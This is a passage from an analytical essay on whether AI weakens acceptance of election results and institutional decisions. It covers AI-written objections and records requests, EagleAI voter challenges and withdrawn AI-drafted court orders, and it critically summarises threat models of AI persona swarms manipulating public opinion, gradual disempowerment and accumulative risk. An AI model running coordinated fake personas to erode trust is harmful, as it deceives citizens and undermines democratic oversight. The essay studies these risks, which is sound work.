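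One study that Simon and Altay cite measured something close to acceptance. Researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on whether those people thought the election was legitimate. However, the study did not test fraud claims made after a defeat.

People are hard to persuade, but this is less reassuring about whether they will accept a result than about how they will vote. A campaign advertisement has to draw people away from the party they already prefer, whereas people on the losing side may want to believe a fraud claim. This helps explain why a few tweets could lower Republicans' confidence in elections in an experiment, although advertising barely changes votes. A challenge to a result also does not always need a mass audience. In Michigan, a fake document could delay certification by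 convincing two members of a county canvass board, even if no voter ever saw it.

Getting people's attention may also be easier after the polls close. The Reuters Institute accepts that AI content could have a stronger effect where information is scarce, and information is scarce in a county with an unexplained delay in its count. But the institute doubts that AI content would work better there than authentic material, and events support that doubt. The security footage from Atlanta in 2020 was real, and so were most of the incidents behind the fraud claims of November 2026.

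Simon and Altay consider politicians' willingness to lie and break norms far more important than AI. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* gives the example of Trump's false claims about noncitizens voting, which he spread through speeches and interviews. In October 2024, more than half of Americans said such voting concerned them. Politicians' behavior matters even more for acceptance of results than for votes, as the contrast between the losers' behavior in 2020 and 2024 suggests.

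Their conclusion that AI has had little effect so far therefore seems right for acceptance too, at least in democracies. Their reasons are weaker grounds for expecting this to continue. They also say they exclude autocracies, where an opposition leader may have no way to be heard without AI. Khan could make his supporters suspicious without AI, but he needed it to speak to them in his own voice.

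Simon and Altay add that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy. Experiments on this have had mixed results. A warning about election security reduced acceptance, but news of deceptive AI campaigning did not clearly make elections seem less fair. An election office that wants to warn voters about fakes could limit the risk by explaining in the same message how to check the count.

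## AI-written objections and AI-assisted rulings

Election offices, courts and agencies have to answer people who object to their decisions. AI makes objections easier to write, and some judges' staff now use it to help draft rulings. Both uses can make people less willing to accept decisions, even without deceiving any voters. If nobody reads a voter's complaint, or a court order contains fabricated quotes, the losing side has a real grievance about the procedure, and people often care more about the procedure than the outcome.

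### Mass challenges to voters in Georgia

Georgia lets voters challenge the eligibility of other people registered in their county. True the Vote, a Texas group that monitors elections, challenged 364,000 Georgians before two US Senate runoffs in 2021, according to AP's *Republicans challenge more than 63,000 voters in Georgia, but few removed*. State lawmakers then specified that a voter could file unlimited challenges. ProPublica obtained data on about 100,000 challenges filed under the new law in 30 of the state's 159 counties and found that six activists had filed about 89,000 of them.

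Activists have since compiled lists with the program EagleAI. Despite its name, it mainly matches voter rolls against other data, which computers could do long before generative AI. OPB's *A data tool being used to challenge voter registrations* (2024) explains that EagleAI scrapes online obituaries because it cannot use the Social Security death records that states check through ERIC, an interstate consortium. Its developer, Rick Richards, has said it would be much more effective with voters' dates of birth.

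Matching without such data tends to produce false alarms. Suppose a hypothetical county has 400,000 registered voters, and 1% of them have died or moved away. A program that flags 90% of those 4,000 people and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would list 3,600 people correctly and 7,920 incorrectly, so more than two-thirds of its challenges would be wrong.

County boards rejected most of the EagleAI lists they saw. Forsyth County dismissed 742 challenges in June 2024 (Niesse, 2024, *Voter challenges based on EagleAI spreadsheets dismissed in Forsyth*), and Cobb County dismissed 2,472 that August (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2024, *Cobb County elections board rejects EagleAI-based voter challenges*). Between July 2024 and the quiet period before the election, four metro Atlanta counties rejected more than 45,000 challenges of all kinds and agreed to remove fewer than 50 voters, by The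 Atlanta Journal-Constitution's count. Challengers did better in ProPublica's earlier data, where about 11,100 challenges succeeded. Most of these only put the voter in "challenged" status, but at least 2,350 people lost their registration.

Such low numbers do not show that nearly everyone on the lists was eligible, because a board may have to reject a challenge to somebody who really has moved. The Brennan Center for Justice explains that, under federal law, a county can remove someone for moving only if the voter confirms the move in writing, or ignores a notice and then doesn't vote in two federal general elections. The Justice Department said in 2024 that the federal ban on systematic removals within 90 days of an election also covers lists made with programs like EagleAI.

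A losing candidate can still use a rejected list. The 45,000 rejected challenges were nearly four times Biden's 2020 margin in Georgia, so the candidate could claim that officials had ignored enough warnings to change the result. Jefferson Griffin's attempt to throw out ballots in North Carolina also began with a comparison of databases. Janice Johnston, a member of Georgia's State Election Board, complained of "blanket refusals" to accept or investigate challenges, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *State Election Board opens investigation into eight Georgia counties*. If county boards did refuse challenges without examining them, her complaint was justified, because state law requires them to hear challenges.

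Richards wants county boards to check challenges with EagleAI too, according to The Current (2024). That would save time, but a board using the same obituaries and address data would repeat the same mistakes, so its agreement with a challenge would add no evidence. In June 2026, the Campaign Legal Center (2026) objected to a proposed Georgia rule that it said would make frivolous mass challenges easier.

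### Waves of records requests

In August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the pillow manufacturer and Trump ally Mike Lindell urged his followers to ask every election office in the country for its cast vote records, which show how machines read individual ballots. A flood of requests began immediately, according to The Washington Post (2022).

Yoder and Tan, of the Center for Election Innovation and Research, describe how much staff time such requests take. Wake County, North Carolina, reported a sevenfold increase in requests between 2020 and 2022 and hired someone just to handle them. Nearly half of Maricopa County's election staff spent four days sorting and scanning 20,000 documents for one request. *The Impact of Public Records Requests on Local Election Officials*, by Gronke and Manson, cites an Oregon clerk who said that an office that once got two or three requests per election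 cycle now got two or three a day. Some people asked Oregon clerks about polling places, which the state doesn't have because it votes by mail.

Kimball's *Unduly Burdensome Public Records Requests and their Effects on Local Election Officials* reports that 62% of local election officials surveyed in 2024 agreed that such requests significantly impeded their work. But officials were describing requests they disliked, and about 13% said they received no burdensome ones. The requesters say they want accountability. Jim Womack, whose group has filed requests across 80 of North Carolina's 100 counties, said in PBS's *Public records requests create challenges for North Carolina’s election system, workers* (2024) that the requests had helped uncover illegal votes. Prosecutors have occasionally charged people with illegal voting, including 19 noncitizens in 2018 and another 19 in 2020.

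Releasing records does not always settle doubts. *How election deniers are using public records to sow doubt in California* (Sabalow, 2026) describes activists who use official records to make disproven claims look credible. Yoder and Tan note that when people misread records and spread false claims about them, more records requests often follow.

The clearest evidence of AI's effect comes from Pennsylvania, where people can appeal to a state office if an agency refuses to release a record. The office received 64% more appeals in a six-month period than in the same period a year earlier, and its director, Liz Wagenseller, attributes part of the increase to AI. Some appeals cited court cases that do not exist, but Wagenseller also said AI had helped many ordinary people through a complicated process (WPSU, *Fighting for public records is more common in Pennsylvania*, 2026). The appeals involve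 schools and police as well as elections, so they do not show how much AI has added to election offices' work.

### Twenty thousand comments on gas heaters

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board usually receives a handful of comments on a proposal. This time it received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing individual letters instead of form letters.

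The district's staff contacted about 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Five replied, and three of them said they had not written the emails. That is alarming, but it is weak evidence about the other emails. Even if the five were typical, the share of senders who had not written theirs could be between about 15% and 95%. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted over half a million people. If so, about 4% responded, which is believable.

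Nobody has established what AI did in this campaign, and the district never concluded that AI wrote the comments. The board also had other reasons to vote no. Despite its title, Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any such rule and that many people at the meeting objected to the cost.

The episode still made the decision harder for the losing side to accept. A Sierra Club official who had supported the fees said the campaign cast doubt on whether the opposition was real. If the board had ignored the emails and adopted the fees, sincere opponents would have had an equally good complaint. An agency that cannot tell which comments are genuine will leave one side with a grievance. The public learned about CiviClick's role through records requests, which also overwhelm election offices.

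### A backlog at certification

Suppose Healy's supporters use AI to file 500 objections a day for ten days, and the county can answer 50 a day. If certification is due on day 14, the county will have answered 700 of the 5,000 objections by the end of that day. The remaining 4,300 would take another 86 days to answer.

The county board usually has to certify anyway, because the law gives it no choice. Healy could then truthfully say that officials had declared the result final with 4,300 objections unanswered. Some of those objections might also be right. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 identify real mistakes, such as swapped totals, and are spread evenly through the pile. What the office finds by day 14 depends on how it chooses what to read:

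| Rule | Objections read | Real mistakes found |
|---|---|---|
| Read in order of arrival | 700 | 7 |
| Use a filter that judges content | about 290 | 45 |
| Refuse anything written with AI | 20 | 20 |

The second row assumes that the filter rejects 95% of the empty objections and, by mistake, 10% of the good ones. The third assumes that AI wrote all the empty objections and 30 of the 50 good ones, and that the office can always tell which objections AI wrote, though in practice it could not.

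The content filter does best, although it rejects five people who are right. Letting them appeal to a human would help, but a campaign could use AI to appeal every rejection. Refusing AI-written objections reduces the backlog fastest but misses most of the real mistakes. Two Pennsylvania senators have nevertheless proposed letting agencies deny records requests on "reasonable suspicion" that AI wrote them. One of them, Tracy Pennycuick, says in *Right-To-Know In PA During The Age Of AI* (2026) that towns were getting obviously AI-generated requests for things like building addresses and opening hours, which she thinks people sent to slow the towns down. Britain's information regulator took the opposite approach in May 2026, advising councils to treat requests consistently however people write them (Eichler, *ICO issues guidance on AI-generated FOI requests*, 2026).

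Other filters also have drawbacks. New Jersey lets officials refuse a request that is substantially the same as one already pending. That rule would have stopped most of the 2022 wave, but AI can give every request a different wording and scope. Fees for burdensome requests have the support of 83% of election officials. One official told Kimball's team that people "pretty quickly back off" when they get a bill, but a well-funded campaign would pay it.

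From 60 days before an election until certification, Colorado gives county election officials up to 20 working days, instead of three, to produce records that are not readily available. The extra time protects the canvass, but officials could lawfully have waited until December, after the state had certified the result, to answer a request filed the day after the 2026 election. Publishing commonly requested records before anyone asks avoids most of these problems, yet only 48% of the officials surveyed supported it.

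The flood of objections in the example is invented, as are the best-known descriptions of AI attacks on election offices. Liz Howard of the Brennan Center presented California legislators with hypothetical scenarios in which AI callers using names from the voter rolls jam an office's phones, and AI writes records requests that each need a separate answer. According to the Albuquerque Journal, an open-government group in New Mexico says deliberate floods of requests did hit East Coast offices during the last presidential election, but does not attribute them to AI.

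### Two court orders withdrawn

Two US federal judges withdrew orders in the summer of 2025 after lawyers pointed out errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion on June 30 in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools on July 20. Between them, the orders misquoted state law, mentioned people unconnected to the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

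The judges explained themselves that October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, wrote to them. Neals (2025) said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Wingate (2025) said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said their chambers normally check every draft several times, and that someone had put an early, unchecked draft on the court's public record by mistake.

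These explanations are plausible, but neither court was very open at first. In August, Wingate had described the errors as "clerical". Neals wrote in a note to his final opinion that the court had withdrawn a preliminary draft issued inadvertently, but he did not mention AI. Both judges removed the faulty orders from public view, saying they did not want anyone to rely on them. Grassley wanted the originals restored so people could see what had happened. He was right, since a court can label an order as withdrawn and still keep it public.

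Neither case concerned an election, but election cases carry the same risk because judges often have to rule within days. If a judge rejected Healy's lawsuit in an order that contained an invented quotation, Healy would have real evidence that the court had been careless. A corrected order with the same outcome might not persuade her supporters that the judge had considered her case.

Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and attach printed copies of the cases it cites. Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing. A complete ban on AI would be hard to follow, because both judges' citation-checking software already includes it.

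### Rules that have stalled

The federal courts sent interim guidance to judges and staff on July 31, 2025, shortly after Wingate's order. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), it cautions against letting AI decide cases, recommends that users check everything AI produces, and asks them to consider whether to disclose its use. The task force that wrote the guidance has made 30 recommendations, including the guidance itself, and expects to offer more within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026) ("The US court system is preparing new rules on the use of AI"). The courts have not published the guidance, so a losing party cannot easily check whether a judge followed it.

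Each of the 94 federal districts sets its own AI policy, and some state courts have moved faster. New York's courts adopted an interim policy for all judges and staff in October 2025 (Ballard, *A Code of Artificial Conduct*). A separate federal proposal, Rule 707, would govern machine-generated opinions offered as evidence without an expert witness. Advisers put off action on AI evidence rules in May 2026 (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*), and by November officials were close to shelving the effort (Law360, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*).

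Many judges already use AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 answered. Over 60% of respondents had used an AI tool for court work at least once, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. About one in four had no official AI policy for their chambers. Because so few judges answered, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about nine points, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

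### Would people accept an AI-assisted ruling?

People generally prefer human judges to AI ones. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarizes a 2024 US study by Kim and Peng, in which participants saw AI judging as riskier and less permissible than human judging. Racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judging more than the majority did, perhaps because some of them trust human judges less. In an earlier Pew survey, 42% of Americans found automated risk scores acceptable in parole decisions and 56% did not.

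*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which people rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than the same proceedings before a human judge. Giving the parties a hearing and making the decision easier to understand both narrowed the gap, and in some circumstances people rated the AI proceeding as no less fair. The gap seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that it could not listen. If so, the gap may shrink as AI improves.

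The best form of explanation is less clear. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) tested different styles of explanation for automated decisions in three experiments and concluded that there may be no best one. An explanation can also make a bad ruling look fair. A language model can write fluent reasons for ruling either way, so the losing side needs reasons it can check against the law and the evidence.

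These studies concern decisions made by AI, whereas the question for courts is mostly about rulings that AI drafts and a human judge reviews. A useful experiment would show people on the losing side the same ruling and vary only what they are told about who drafted and checked it. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,570 people in each group. Even if review reassured people in an experiment, it might reassure them less in practice, since Neals and Wingate both had review procedures that their staff bypassed.

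Fears about the accuracy of AI rulings are partly out of date. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model the same materials that human judges had received in earlier experiments by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. In one, US federal judges ruling on an appeal in a war crimes case were influenced more by how sympathetic the defendant seemed than by precedent. The model followed precedent more accurately. The paper leaves open whether that makes the model a better judge, but it probably would in a dispute over certifying election results, where the law leaves officials almost no discretion.

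Older tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date have a mixed record. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies in which such tools were more consistent than judges. It also reviews one in which a tool's recommendations were less accurate than judges' own decisions and needlessly harsh about cash bail.

### Help for people without lawyers

People without lawyers filed 49% of appeals in the federal Ninth Circuit last year, and often wrote them by hand. The court uses AI to turn their handwriting into readable text, according to InternetUA. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits also use AI to check whether filings meet formal requirements. Jeffrey Sutton, a Sixth Circuit judge, says that this lets clerks tell people what to correct and resubmit, and that the AI does not reject appeals.

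Records offices could get similar help. Experts quoted in Route Fifty's *How public records requests could help ‘fight AI with AI’* (2026) suggest having AI find relevant documents and mark private details for removal before a person checks the result. An election office could use AI to group objections by precinct and compare each one with the returns. AI could also draft a plain answer for a clerk to verify, saying which totals the office had checked and how to ask for a recount. If this let the county in the earlier example answer 360 objections a day instead of 50, it could respond to all 5,000 by day 14.

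## Threat models of gradual institutional erosion

Several writers argue that AI could cause gradual erosion, a lasting loss of institutional authority that builds up from many small harms with no single decisive event. One such harm, such as a withdrawn court order or a few thousand unanswered objections, would rarely bring down an institution. These arguments are threat models, or accounts of who or what causes the harm, by which steps and under which conditions. Some concern whether people accept decisions that officials have already made, while others concern people's control over the future and apply to disputed elections only with an added step.

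### Arguments about decisions already made

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe groups of AI agents that could wear down trust in public institutions. The agents in a swarm keep the same identities over time, remember earlier conversations, coordinate with one another and adapt to people's reactions, all with little human supervision. The argument runs as follows, with the loss of acceptance in bold:

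1. One operator runs thousands of AI personas on several platforms.
2. The personas join different communities and spread doubts about an election commission, a court or a statistics office, so that many independent people seem to share them.
3. Real people adjust their opinions to what others seem to think, and their trust in official procedures falls.
4. **Enough people come to tolerate emergency measures, such as postponing an election or rejecting certified results.**

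This argument applies directly to certified election results, because they are decisions already made. Schroeder and colleagues describe the outcome as possible, and more likely on platforms that reward engagement more than authenticity.

AI models can already work in teams, but none of the disputes in earlier sections involved a documented swarm. Romania's 25,000 suddenly active TikTok accounts came closest, and the court that annulled the election identified no AI system behind them. The evidence that such accounts change minds is also mixed. Schroeder and colleagues cite Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI would overcome the limits of human-run operations. AI would certainly produce more posts, but to overcome those limits it would also have to get them to the other 99% of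 users.

Berlinski and colleagues found that tweets alleging fraud lowered Republicans' confidence in elections, but well-known politicians had written those tweets. A closer test of the AI threat would show people the same allegations from a dozen strangers. The last step, rejecting certified results, does not require AI. Many Americans supported it in 2020 after a president asked them to.

A swarm could also do damage after it is discovered. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators might welcome exposure, because people who learn that many accounts are fake will start to doubt the real ones. If Healy's supporters complained honestly about the count, Pratt could then dismiss them as bots, much as the liar's dividend lets people dismiss real recordings as fakes.

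Hartzog and Silbey (2026), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, find the threat inside the institutions themselves. The two law professors call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mean the rule of law, universities, the press and democratic life. Their argument has six steps:

1. An institution gives AI work that its staff used to do, because AI is cheap and seems accurate.
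2. Staff lose skills and stop passing on what they know, while somebody still has to correct the AI's mistakes.
3. Rules and moral choices disappear into software, where the people they affect cannot question them.
4. **People stop seeing the institution's decisions as legitimate.**
5. People deal with AI instead of each other, so they are less able to cooperate in repairing the institution.
6. The institution can no longer adapt or command support, and it fails.

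Their main examples are of decisions already made. In one, the tax agency tells a citizen to pay $100,000 in back taxes because its AI system found the debt, but nobody at the agency knows how. In another, a judge imposes a sentence well above what the prosecutor recommended and explains only that the AI system is reliable. The election equivalent would be a county that rejected 300 of Healy's mail ballots because software flagged the signatures. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) adds that officials could blame the machine when a policy fails. An airline has already tried this by describing its chatbot as a legal entity responsible for its own decisions.

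Some experimental evidence links unexplained decisions to lost legitimacy, since people thought an AI judge was fairer when its decision was easier to understand. Making AI decisions easier to understand might therefore help preserve legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey argue that institutions under pressure to save time and money will weaken such safeguards. The orders that Judges Neals and Wingate withdrew partly support this prediction.

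The final step is much weaker, because nobody has shown that either judge's court lost authority, let alone that courts in general are failing because of AI. Hartzog and Silbey also concede that slow, expensive institutions lose public trust even without AI. A county that leaves 4,300 objections unanswered because it refuses to use software has a legitimacy problem too. Their argument applies best to judgments, such as whether two signatures match. It applies less when software compares tally sheets with published totals, because anyone can repeat the comparison and no moral choice is involved.

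### Arguments that need an extra step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them, for example by voting, and partly because they depend on human work and thought.
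3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where an economy or a state already rewards harmful behavior, AI systems may respond to those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one area spread to others, as when companies use their wealth to shape laws.
6. People eventually cannot command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to meet their basic needs.

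Kulveit and colleagues treat voting as a way of controlling the state and do not discuss whether losers believe the count or accept the result. But they do explain that even collecting taxes and keeping order depend mostly on voluntary compliance. That point can be extended. **Once AI generates a government's revenue and staffs its police, the government no longer needs the consent of people who voted against it**, and it may not need to leave office when they outvote it.

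In the swarm argument, people withdraw their consent. In this threat model, they might accept or reject results exactly as before, but their opinion would stop mattering. This happened without AI in Venezuela, where the army kept Nicolás Maduro in office after he lost the election.

Kulveit and colleagues support their claim with rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on taxpayers. Such states can ignore their citizens, but not all do. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established habits of acceptance can outlast a government's need for them. The economic change has also barely begun. Kulveit and colleagues note that labor's share of US national income has stayed around 60% for over a century.

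Disputed elections usually involve somebody who wants power, and refusing to concede is intentional. The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*, however, does not require a plot, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional. A threat model for elections therefore has to add a politician who takes advantage of the gradual erosion.

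Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, supplies the idea of accumulation. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The accumulative path looks like this:

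1. Various AI systems cause separate harms, including manipulation, security breaches, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights.
2. The harms spread through connected institutions and make one another worse.
3. **Society recovers only partly each time, and trust in its institutions declines.**
4. A trigger arrives. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, it is a cyberattack on power grids across three continents.
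5. **People who distrust official information and one another fail to organize a joint response.**
6. Unrest and wars follow, and civilization does not recover.

Elections play no special part in this scenario, so it too must be extended to cover them. A disputed election result could be one of the smaller harms, or the trigger if it came during another crisis.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that they are irreversible, because most economies recovered. Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment without probabilities for its steps.

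*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People could stop accepting election results and other institutional decisions without that progress. Existing image generators can already forge a convincing photograph of ballots being burned, and they would remain available if progress stopped.

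### Does confidence swing or decline?

Kasirzadeh draws accumulative risk as a zigzag, with partial recoveries along a worsening trend. US voters' confidence in elections also rises and falls in surveys because of the winner effect, in which voters are more confident when their candidate wins. It is much less clear whether confidence is declining over the long run, as the threat model requires.

An illustration with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a party's supporters start with a confidence score of 70. It falls by 15 after a disputed loss and recovers by *r* after the next win. After *n* cycles of one loss and one win, confidence stands at

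70 − *n*(15 − *r*)

If *r* is 15, confidence returns to 70 after each drop to 55. If *r* is 12, it loses 3 points per cycle and falls to 40 after ten cycles. The first cycle would hardly look alarming, since a recovery from 55 to 67 seems nearly complete.

The formula assumes that the recovery is always the same size. Perhaps a win instead restores 80% of the distance back to 70. That also gives 12 points in the first cycle, but recoveries get larger as confidence sinks, and the decline soon stops:

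| Recovery after a win | After 1 cycle | After 2 cycles | After 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 12 points | 67 | 64 | 40 |
| 80% of the distance back to 70 | 67 | 66.4 | 66.3 |

One cycle of data is therefore not enough to tell a dangerous decline from a harmless one. If a party alternately loses and wins presidential elections, each cycle takes eight years and the fall to 40 takes eighty, which would give institutions a long time to respond. AI would make the threat more urgent if it made confidence fall further after each disputed loss. If the drop were 18 points instead of 15 and the recovery stayed at 12, confidence would reach 40 in half the time.

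The model also has no threshold at which low confidence becomes dangerous. The Hoover Institution says that more than 30% of voters tell pollsters they are not sure results will be accurate, and considers this too high for a democracy to sustain. Yet after the 2020 election only 21% of Trump's voters thought it had been run well, and Joe Biden still took office, so officials' actions may matter more than the average level of voter confidence.

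To estimate the net change, researchers would need to ask the same people the same question before and after every election, through at least two losses and two wins for each party. Following the same people matters because those who lose trust may also leave their party, which would make its remaining supporters look more trusting. Existing surveys disagree. Pew's polls suggest that trust has fully recovered among Trump's voters, while Gallup's suggest that it is still declining among Republicans.

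Separate polls would also need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 67% between two polls, each would need about 3,700 supporters of the party in question, several times the number in a typical national survey. A survey that followed the same people would need fewer of them, because each person's answers tend to be similar from one wave to the next.

Researchers could check for institutional erosion by counting how many defeated candidates concede, how many canvass boards refuse to certify results, and how often officials obey court orders. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the complexity of laws, the role of AI in courts and security forces, and how well democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. It would take little extra work to also track whether losers accept election results and other decisions.

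Even a proven decline in acceptance would not show that AI caused it. Researchers could get stronger evidence by randomly offering some voters accurate AI-written explanations during a real dispute, then following voters until their party next won. This could show whether the explanations make the fall in acceptance smaller or the later recovery larger. Running the opposite experiment, with fake evidence in a live dispute, would be unethical.

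### Four objections

The first objection is that politicians drive the rejection of results, whatever the technology. The contrast between Donald Trump's voters in 2020 and Kamala Harris's in 2024 supports this, and Schroeder and colleagues themselves describe domestic political elites as major drivers of disinformation. But politicians also respond to their supporters, and an AI swarm that made a candidate's supporters look eager to fight could affect the decision to concede. AI might also help candidates who lack Trump's money and fame. The evidence so far supports the objection, which implies that a candidate's conduct does more than AI to determine the 15-point fall in the model.

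Others, including Simon and Altay, argue that the effect of misinformation is limited by how much people want it, but a defeat makes the losing side want it more. The objection doesn't undermine Hartzog and Silbey's argument either, because a voter whose ballot a county wrongly rejects has a grievance whether or not anyone wants misinformation.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a reason to expect institutions to cope. It compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. New abilities can appear quickly, but organizations change slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm, and this leaves time to adapt. The paper recommends making society more resilient rather than trying to keep most people from having access to powerful AI.

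Institutions have adapted in several of the cases above. Congress rewrote the rules for counting electoral votes within two years of the Capitol riot, South Korea added a hand check of ballots, and Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft. But AI has spread faster in some places than the comparison with electricity suggests. Many federal judges have used AI for court work, and some chambers still have no official policy on it. States also have few chances to learn from elections, because they can usually test a new rule in a major statewide dispute only every two years.

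Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to worsen existing problems such as declining social trust and democratic backsliding, and they rank these above the danger of an AI takeover. They relate this view to Kasirzadeh's distinction but doubt that accumulated harms would threaten humanity's existence. Hartzog and Silbey cite an earlier book by Narayanan and Kapoor in support of a far gloomier conclusion. The two pairs disagree mainly about whether institutions repair themselves faster than AI damages them, and none of these works measures either speed.

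AI can also strengthen verification, for example by reading every handwritten tally form and flagging those that don't match the official totals. Summerfield and colleagues see other benefits too, and cite a study in which people preferred an AI system's statements of their group's shared views to statements written by humans. Such tools might help the two parties agree on audit rules before anyone knows who has won.

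A better way to verify results raises acceptance only if losers trust it. Trump dismissed an unfavorable hand count by a firm his own side had chosen. Verification is probably better at persuading canvassers, judges and undecided voters than a candidate who has already decided to fight the result. It is still valuable because those people often determine whether a challenge succeeds.

### How lost acceptance could make other dangers worse

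A widely distrusted election gives someone trying to seize power the excuse they need. Yoon Suk Yeol said he had sent soldiers into South Korea's election commission to inspect its systems. A ruler could similarly claim that an AI swarm had corrupted the vote and that only emergency rule could protect democracy. Citizens who disagreed about the result would struggle to unite against emergency rule, as Fearon's model predicts.

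Attempts to overturn elections have often failed because people refused to help. In Brazil, for example, the heads of the army and air force would not join a coup. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this protection by replacing the members of security forces, who can disobey orders, with machines built to obey. AI might also let a state predict protests and stop them before they grow.

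The loss of acceptance for institutional decisions and automation would reinforce each other. Suppose, for illustration, that a seizure of power fails if even one key person refuses an order, and that each person decides independently. The table shows the chance that nobody refuses.

| Chance that each person refuses | Ten key people | Three key people, AI does the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 51% |
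| 10%, because many believe the election was stolen | 35% | 73% |

Automation alone raises the chance of success from 11% to 51%, distrust alone raises it to 35%, and the two together raise it to 73%. Real officers talk to each other, and one refusal is not always enough, so these numbers show only the direction of the effect. Developers could also build military systems that reject unlawful orders, though somebody would still have to decide which orders are unlawful when the election is in dispute.

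Weak acceptance of institutional decisions could also hinder action on the risks of AI. A rule that forces a company to withdraw a dangerous model hurts the company, its investors and its users. They may obey a regulator they consider fair even if they think it is wrong. If they believe officials rigged the safety tests, they will have more reason to evade the order or wait for a friendlier government. Kulveit and colleagues warn that limiting AI would often mean giving up economic value, which makes evasion tempting, and that many countries would have to adopt limits together. Each government would then have to trust evidence that others were complying.

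However, people who think AI is ruining elections may demand stricter rules, as the experiment by Jungherr and colleagues suggests. So there is less danger that nobody will want to act than that governments will pass rules the losing side never accepts and repeals as soon as it can.

### Using fear of erosion against critics

Officials who believe that doubt itself threatens democracy may treat every doubter as a threat. De Icaza recommends that election authorities work with platforms to limit demonstrably false claims, and notes that many authorities can impose fines or order posts removed. Venezuela's electoral council would willingly have used such powers against the people who posted genuine tally sheets in July 2024.

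De Icaza's own definitions provide some protection because they separate fraud, which must be deliberate and large enough to distort the result, from administrative errors and unfair rules such as gerrymandering. Observers from the Organization of American States judged Honduras's 2025 election deeply flawed but not fraudulent. A Honduran who posted that the election was deeply flawed would have agreed with the observers, but an authority worried about public trust might still have wanted the post removed. Brad Raffensperger blurred the same distinction when he responded to Philip Stark's criticism of Georgia's audit.

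Defenses against swarms carry a similar risk. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for fake identities and suspicious coordination, so that nobody has to rule on what is true. They admit that genuine grassroots campaigns can look coordinated too. Nearly 50,000 Poles sent their Supreme Court the same complaint in 2025, and a detector searching for copied text would have flagged them all. Suppose 10,000 accounts question Pratt's win, 1,000 of them are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. Removing every flagged account would eliminate 900 fakes and silence 450 real people.

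Schroeder and colleagues also warn that a government could use its own AI agents, built to counter manipulation, to suppress dissent or promote incumbents. They would allow such agents only with independent oversight, public criteria and clear labels. Kulveit and colleagues raise the broader problem that a state controlling speech to protect people from AI gains power over the citizens who are supposed to hold it accountable.

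Election officials can avoid much of this by checking the claim instead of the account that posted it. Whether a voter or an AI agent posts that a polling station in Kraków swapped two candidates' totals, officials can settle the matter by recounting the ballots.
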